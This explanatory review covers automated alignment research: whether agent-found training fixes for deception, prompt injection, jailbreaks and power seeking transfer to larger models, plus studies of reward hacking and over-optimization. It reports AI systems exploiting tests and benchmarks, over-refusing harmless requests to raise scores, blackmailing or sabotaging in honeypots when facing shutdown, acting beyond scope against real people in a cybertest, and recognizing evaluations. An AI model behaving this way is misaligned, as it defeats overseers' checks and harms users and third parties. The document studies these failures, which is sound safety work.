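A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The search ranks methods by the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. If a method closes 80%, 60% and 40%, its score is

(0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.58.

If the third benchmark does not improve at all, the product is zero and so is the score, although an ordinary average would be 47%. An agent therefore gets no credit for a method that does not improve one of the benchmarks. However, the score is very sensitive to noise near zero. Closing just 1% of the gap on the third benchmark would raise the score from 0 to 17%.

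The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the trained model does clearly worse on any of three capability tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as formatting rules).

Two further tests did not count toward the agents' scores. The agents did not know about the first, a benchmark for each failure. The second was an audit with Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario, talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and rates its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10.

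### Results on small and larger models

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the small model, measured on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. The last two columns give the larger model the team then tried a winning method on.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model | Size increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2× |
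| Deception (saying what it knows to be false) | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7× |
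| Hallucination (claims a source does not support) | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2× |

Most of these percentages are the best of 150 or more noisy scores, so luck inflates them somewhat. On the hidden benchmarks, which are a fairer test, the top-ranked method beat the untrained small model for all ten failures.

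For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the highest hidden-benchmark score on the small model to test on the larger model. They report that its gain on the hidden benchmark carried over to the larger model for every failure. In the Petri audits, the small models were safer than before training for almost every failure and conversation length, and the larger ones were at least as safe as before. The audits are better evidence than the hidden benchmark because the team had not used them to choose the methods.

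Six of the ten larger models were at most twice the size of the small one. Four of the ten came from a different model family, so those tests changed the architecture and earlier training as well as the size. The recipes still worked, which is encouraging, but these other changes make the effect of size harder to isolate. The cleanest test of a big increase in size is deception, where both models were Gemma models.

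The hidden benchmarks also differed in how much generalization they required. The power-seeking benchmark used unseen text-adventure games from a collection the agents were already optimizing on. The prompt-injection benchmark required the model to use software tools and ignore instructions planted in the tools' output, a setting the other benchmarks did not include.

Methods that scored well on benchmarks did not always do well in audits. On the small models, the winning method for deception closed 82% of the benchmark gap, and the one for prompt injection closed 79%. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest rating, but the deception rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way. Evidently, much of the deception that the benchmarks no longer detected was still present in open-ended conversation.

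Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for these two failures. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking matched the winner's rating of 5.4. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method scored 2.5, nearly as good as the winner's 2.1. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore brought little or no extra safety in the audits. The lowest-ranked deception method with a positive benchmark score left the model with a rating of 8.1, which was worse than no training.

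### Why these recipes might transfer

The winning training recipe against deception first asks the model plain factual questions and records its answers. It then asks the same questions under pressure, for example by offering a $200 tip for telling the user what they want to hear, and trains the model to give its original answer. Other prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Without the true statements, it could learn to contradict whatever the prompt claimed. Further examples teach it to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

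The recipe produces just over 2,000 examples, with factual answers that come from the model being trained. It can generate new examples using a larger model's own answers, which partly solves the problem of adapting them to that model. Across all ten failures, 74% of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed used the model's own output in this way.

This consistency training works only if the model answers honestly when there is no pressure. If a more capable model already misled people in ordinary conversation, the same training could make it do so more consistently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has.

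The agents also stayed close to published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The best human proposal for deception used the same basic idea as the agents' best method. This similarity to published work may have helped the agents' methods transfer, as it seems to have helped the reinforcement-learning rules that Goldie and colleagues had a language model write.

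The choice of loss mattered more than the data, at least for sycophancy. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 6.0% of the gap using public datasets and 4.5% using data they designed. Allowing one more loss term, which trains the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%. Each condition had a single run. The comparison also used only the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, so it can't show whether a better loss also transfers better to larger models.

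### Optimizing a single benchmark

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search with only one benchmark in the score. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks from the main search, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The researchers conclude that optimizing one benchmark does not reliably produce a method that generalizes. But the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, almost as much as on the one it had been optimized for. This is probably because both benchmarks involve instructions planted in material the model has to process, while the other two benchmarks come from a game in which players try to break through a model's defenses.

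This weakens the main result a little. This narrow method would have passed easily if the team had judged it by the hidden benchmark alone, so a good score on one hidden benchmark can't show that a method has fixed the failure in general, on a small model or a large one. The full suite of benchmarks and the audits are also needed.

In a larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods, with each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. On three scores that a team had not optimized, its winning method changed the average by at most 0.03. One of those scores measures how often the model answers harmless requests, so the average could hide a safety gain that came from refusing more. Even so, the methods clearly did much less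 outside the benchmark they were built for.

Refusing more was also the easiest way to raise a score. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that passed. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* draws on three case studies at the AI safety group Arcadia Impact and similarly warns that the scores agents optimize often fail to capture the purpose of an alignment task.

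### What the capability check let through

The capability check compares 95% confidence intervals for the model's score before and after training, and rejects a method only if the second interval lies entirely below the first. On a 200-question test with a score near 75%, each interval extends six or seven points in either direction, so the intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", and estimate that it misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points.

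All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, and the fixes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking fix, which had closed the largest share of its safety gap, lowered the mathematics score by 10 points, and the social-bias fix lowered it by 5. The general knowledge score stayed level or rose for eight of the ten.

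Each of these drops is small enough to pass the check, but together they are unlikely to be noise. If training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 200 times, even allowing for the ten runs sharing five small models. Testing the difference between the two scores directly would be more sensitive than comparing their intervals. It would flag a drop of about 9 points, so it would probably have caught most of the five large drops.

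*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the same report, describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability". That is a fairer summary than the claim in Anthropic's announcement that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

### Searching directly on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on three much larger models. The agents searched on each large model itself, so these experiments did not test transfer from a small model.

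Two of the models were open, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each, trying to improve ten kinds of behavior at once, as scored by Petri audits. Of these ten, only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty were clearly among the original ten failures. The others include self-harm, child safety and harmful uplift, which means helping someone do something dangerous.

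The average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.5 to 4.3 on Qwen2.5-72B. The best accepted method for GLM-4-32B closed 54% of the gap for sexual content but only 9% for harmful uplift. Another method did better on nine of the ten behaviors, but it failed the team's checks because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-72B, all 12 rejected methods that outscored the best accepted method also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

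The third model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Here the researcher was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, which could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

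That comes surprisingly close to the released model, but the comparison favors the agent. Its 65% is the best of many attempts at the audit it was optimizing, whereas Anthropic's production training must address far more than ten failures. Anthropic's claim that the new recipe is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is misleading for the same reason. Chen and colleagues are more careful and say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

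Direct search avoids the transfer problem but needs far more computing. Each of the twelve agents had eight GPUs for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total per model. A typical search on a small model used around 100 GPU-hours for training. A useful next experiment would be to run the small-model recipes unchanged on Qwen2.5-72B and compare them with the recipe the agents found there directly, to measure how much safety is lost by searching on a small model.

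### Why the April method failed and these did not

The April method had no measurable benefit on Claude Sonnet 4, while all ten August recipes had some benefit on a larger model. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

One difference is that the April agents optimized for a single dataset, with unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was finding scores that agents can optimize without overfitting. The August study used several benchmarks for each failure, and its single-benchmark experiments suggest that this variety helped methods work on new tests. But those experiments kept the model the same, so they don't show whether variety also helps methods work on larger models.

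The April test was also a bigger jump, to a production model with new data and a new training system. In August, the team ran each recipe on another open chat model and measured the results with the same hidden benchmark as before.

The April method needed clear preferences from an untuned base model, which the team could not get from Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the August recipes, by contrast, only needed the model to answer questions or write text, which any chat model can do.

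Finally, the August recipes had an easier standard to meet. To be useful, the April method had to beat ordinary training on uncorrected labels. On the larger models in August, Chen and colleagues compared each recipe with the model before any extra training. On the small models, the agents' methods outperformed proposals from 28 human researchers, who had no chance to revise them, but there was no similar comparison on the larger models. Ordinary safety training might also have beaten the August baseline, so a recipe could have lost its whole advantage over standard methods and still have counted as a success.

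No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. The August results therefore don't show that the April method failed because its search was too narrow, or that the August recipes would work on Claude Sonnet 4.

### How far the result extends

The largest model in the transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Qwen2.5-72B and less than a tenth as many as Kim and colleagues' 155-billion-parameter model. The tests also used only one larger model for each failure, which is too few to tell whether a recipe's benefit was already shrinking as models grew.

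Production models usually go through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as programming. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive this training. Half an hour of fine-tuning may change behavior only shallowly, and later training that rewards completing tasks could undo the change. They could check this by training one of the repaired models on programming problems and auditing it again.

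Claude models also filled nearly every role in the study. They proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and rated the audits. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with shared weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers would. If Claude models tend to miss some kind of deception, an agent might fail to fix it and the auditor might fail to notice. The public benchmarks offer some protection because other researchers designed them, but language models grade some of those too.

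The search also works only on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because weaker models rarely show them. A search on a 2-billion-parameter model can't select against behavior that the model isn't capable of.

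## When a more capable model exploits a fixed reward

A reward can be safe on a small model only because the model cannot exploit it. Suppose a training procedure rewards a model for every unit test its code passes. A weak model can increase its reward only by writing better code. A stronger model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, and training on the same reward then reinforces the cheating.

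Researchers call this reward hacking. They also use the term "over-optimization" when the true reward (what people actually want) rises and then falls as a model trains on a proxy.

### A car that stops on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. They varied capability mainly by scaling the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some experiments they instead varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. The table shows one proxy from each environment.

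| Environment | True reward | Proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Short average commute | High average speed | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Health, economy and political cost | Health and economy only | Fell suddenly |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost of treatment | Low health risk | Fell without a sudden shift |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Game points | Survive while shooting little | Did not fall |

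In the traffic environment, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

A made-up example shows how this raises the average speed. Suppose 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have a kilometer to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 20 meters per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 22 meters per second and arrive about 5 seconds earlier. The average speed, counting the stationary car as zero, rises from 20 to 20.9 meters per second. But the stationary car never arrives, so the average commute reaches 73 seconds after ten minutes and keeps growing. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a version of the same environment, the stopped car also blocks everyone behind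 it on the ramp.

Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward in more capable agents. For four of these, the drop came abruptly at a certain network size, along with a visible change in behavior. Results from smaller networks would have given little warning.

The highway case is the most extreme, because it was the only one tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated. But agents also hacked proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, which is more worrying because such proxies would pass an ordinary check.

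Other results are less clear-cut. Larger networks kept diabetes patients healthier but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. In Riverraid, larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned them points. The proxy and the true reward rose together, although a few agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

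### How far can training go before the true reward falls?

In language models, the decline can be gradual enough to fit a curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers and used them as proxies.

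The team optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The distance d from the starting model is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

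The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's mistakes pull it down. (This β has nothing to do with the β in DPO.)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows these peaks for made-up values, with α = 1 throughout.

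| | Best-of-n, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1 | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 | 55 | 148 |

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in the first column corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 would raise the KL divergence to 9 and lower the gold reward to 0.75, even though the proxy's score would still rise. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

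In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the gold reward starts to fall, and the gold reward peaks higher, as the last two columns show.

An automated search puts the same kind of pressure on its meta-objective, because picking the best of 150 recipes by benchmark score is a form of best-of-n sampling. This may partly explain why Anthropic's top-ranked recipe against deception did no better in audits than one from the middle of the ranking.

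### Do larger policies over-optimize sooner?

For language models, the policy is the model being trained on the reward. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training.

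This evidence is reassuring but limited, because two model sizes are too few to reveal a threshold like the ones in the traffic environment. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at the amount of preference data instead. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

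√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further training can add little true reward and risks reducing it. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M only from 9.2 to 13.8. If we ignore how well comparisons carry over between prompts, a hundred times as much data supports 1.5 times the KL divergence and a gain about 22% larger.

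The size of the policy doesn't appear in this formula. But the proof assumes each answer's quality is an independent random draw, and the experiments sampled answers from a single 4-billion-parameter model. A stronger policy might find errors in the reward model that these answers would never reveal.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that larger policies peaked earlier in training, but only when the judge reasoned before deciding. The policies were language models trained to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge stood in for true quality. With the smaller judge reasoning, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the run, at around 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step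 130. A team that had chosen the length of training on the 1.7-billion-parameter policy would have trained the largest one for more than three times as many steps as it took to peak.

The largest policy still had the highest peak rating, so stopping its training earlier would have been enough. When the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies just reached higher ratings. A simple accuracy test would not have predicted this difference, because the reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories.

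These results depend on the large judge, which may itself be easy to fool. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line.

### The same rise and fall with DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss, they tried seven strengths of the pull towards the reference model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

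As models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When models were only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference model, performance often peaked just a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The training loss had little relationship with the win rate, so it was not useful for detecting this peak.

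In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had the worst over-optimization, which began almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and, with IPO, hardly over-optimized at all. Weaker models also relied more on simple features such as length. If people tend to prefer longer summaries, a weak model may learn mainly to write more, while a stronger one can also learn what makes a summary good. A search on small models could therefore reject a loss that would work well on a larger one.

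### Coding agents and flawed tests

Recent evidence on the most capable models comes mostly from coding benchmarks, which use automatic tests to check solutions. These benchmarks show whether a trained model takes a shortcut when the tests allow one, but they aren't part of its training.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs for the data company Scale AI. On SWEBench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, models often looked up the official fix in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks in which at least one run clearly exploited the benchmark.

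| Model | Tasks | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks of reward hacking grow directly with capability. The first two models from each company fit that view, but the third contradicts it. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the third model's drop to better alignment, because the models didn't all have the same access to version histories and the internet. The same caveat applies to the earlier rise.

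Comparisons between models also mix the effects of capability and training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey therefore draws no general conclusion about scale from such rates.

Whether an agent hacks depends at least as much on the task as on the model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that an automatic check flagged most runs on one benchmark for hacking, while no agent hacked in any run on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and five of seven agents had hacking rates above 50%. Prompting the agents to care about valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

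Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how this behavior develops during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes, one of which let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

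When the team closed two of the loopholes, the model switched to the third. Training on the complete tests almost eliminated the cheating, but when the flawed tests returned, frequent cheating came back within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Repairing a reward after a model has learned to exploit it may therefore hide the problem rather than remove it.

### Larger models can also do better with a flawed reward

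In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less hacking in larger models trained with the same flawed reward. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The reward strongly favored refusals and didn't check whether an answer was right. A much larger model classed 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, but only 18.3% of the largest model's.

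The reward still made the largest model worse, with 54.9% of its answers worse than before reinforcement learning. A better reward, which also compared answers with a reference answer, improved average quality at every size, though only slightly for the smallest model.

Model size also changed which reinforcement-learning algorithm had the lowest hacking rate. Yao and colleagues tested three algorithms with an extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal phrase. With DAPO, the hacking rate was 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, far higher than with GRPO. At 8 billion, DAPO's rate was 45.5%, the lowest of the three, so a search on the smallest model would have rejected the algorithm that did best at 8 billion.

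*SpecBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from coding. It lets agents see some of the tests for a program but not others. Strong and weak models alike did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, apparently because they were better at inferring what the program was meant to do. Every model still scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

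This is compatible with the earlier rise in cheating on SWEBench Pro, because the two studies measured different things. The gap in *SpecBench* includes honest attempts that are too fragile to pass the hidden tests, and models that program better produce fewer of them. Luo and colleagues counted only cases with evidence of deliberate exploitation.

### Systematic or incoherent errors?

A model that exploits a reward fails in a consistent direction. Models can also fail inconsistently, doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They split a model's error into two parts:

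error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average output is right, so all of the error comes from variance. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and frontier models the team measured. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the team trained models to imitate an optimizer, and bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The team concludes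 that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion doesn't cover flawed rewards. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. For other cases, they split the bias again:

bias = (behavior − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

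They expect the variance and the first part of the bias to shrink towards zero as models improve. The second part of the bias would remain, and they worry that it would come to dominate the error.

The two parts of the bias can also cancel in a weak model. In this made-up example, the training objective is too high by 3:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior minus training objective | −2 | 0 |
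| Training objective minus intended objective | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 8 | 1 |
| Error against the training objective | 12 | 1 |
| Error against the intended objective | 9 | 10 |
| Share of that error due to bias | 11% | 90% |

The strong model is twelve times better by the training objective but slightly worse by what people want, and most of its error is now systematic. The small networks in the traffic environment benefited from a similar cancellation, because their failure to reach the highest average speed kept them close to what people wanted.

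### What decides which effect wins?

Greater capability is most dangerous when the highest-scoring behavior is unintended and takes some skill to find. For example, a model can look up a fix in a version history only if it knows how version histories work. Long training against a fixed reward adds to the danger, especially if the judge makes mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on.

Greater capability tends to help when the weaker model's main problem is doing the task badly. The small models that relied on length and the coding agents that wrote fragile programs had missed part of the task defined by the data or the specification, rather than found a clever trick. Larger models also do better when doing the task well is the easiest way to get a high score, as in Riverraid.

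A search on small models can reproduce some of the pressure that a stronger model would put on a reward. It can train the models for longer, or pick the best of thousands of answers instead of a few. This added pressure should expose many weak reward models, since Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose and then fell even with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. But it won't expose a loophole that the small model never finds, however many answers the model writes.

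## Would safety tests reveal the failure?

Researchers have to run safety tests on the larger model to find faults that never appear in the small one. The tests work only if a good score means the same thing on both models.

### Training data that resembles the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes chose to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

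| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts, and in every one the AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. It still helped surprisingly little. For the next two, the team added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics while it wrote the answers, then removed the instructions before training. The advice data looks quite different from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. (The post's introduction gives the result for this dataset as zero,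 but the detailed results imply about 1%.)

An automated search that ranked recipes by honeypot score would rank the last two rows equally. But in a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

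They saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on Sonnet 4.

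The data only partly supports the team's explanation that learning why an action is wrong generalizes better than copying good actions. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, the last of which was to rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no added data. Yet the unrevised answers presumably contained reasons too, because the model that wrote them was told to follow the constitution. The quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal.

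Training on a large dataset of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs provides better evidence. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and resemblance to the test can't easily explain the drop, because the stories were not written around blackmail or the honeypots.

An automated search therefore needs at least one test that looks nothing like the training data. The agents in Anthropic's August experiments knew which benchmarks counted, so they could have written training examples that resembled those benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

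### Safe in chat, less safe with tools

Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents that read email, run code and use other tools. Anthropic had already found, in a November 2025 study of misalignment from reward hacking, that chat-style safety training improved behavior in chat more than in agentic tasks.

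To see whether more varied training would help, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on harmful requests in ordinary chat, then added versions of the same requests with longer instructions and descriptions of tools. The user's message stayed the same and the tools were never useful for the task, but honeypot scores still improved faster. In the post's introduction, they write that this "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in the results section they describe the improvement as small but significant. The more modest description is the safer reading.

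Small details of the context can matter too. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training apparently depended partly on the name.

A model's judgments about harm can differ from its actions, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated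 person did not lower the attack rate, yet the model often called the same attack harmful when AISI asked about it separately.

If a failure occurs in 21% of runs, thirteen runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas thousands of questions about whether hacking a stranger is wrong might never reveal it. This is a problem for searches on small models, because a model with 2 billion parameters may not be able to carry out a long task with tools. Researchers will therefore tend to score it on chat, even though the larger model may then work mostly as an agent.

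### Models that recognize tests

A model might also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they disagree about how it changes with model size.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on prompts that resembled either tests or ordinary use. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, called a probe. They measured how well the probe separated 400 new prompts of the two kinds. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

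The signal grew smoothly with model size, which the team says could help forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. But they excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow this trend, because other researchers had found signs that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and included Qwen. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Guessing would be right half the time.

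| Model | Probe score (AUROC) | Best layer, as share of depth | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

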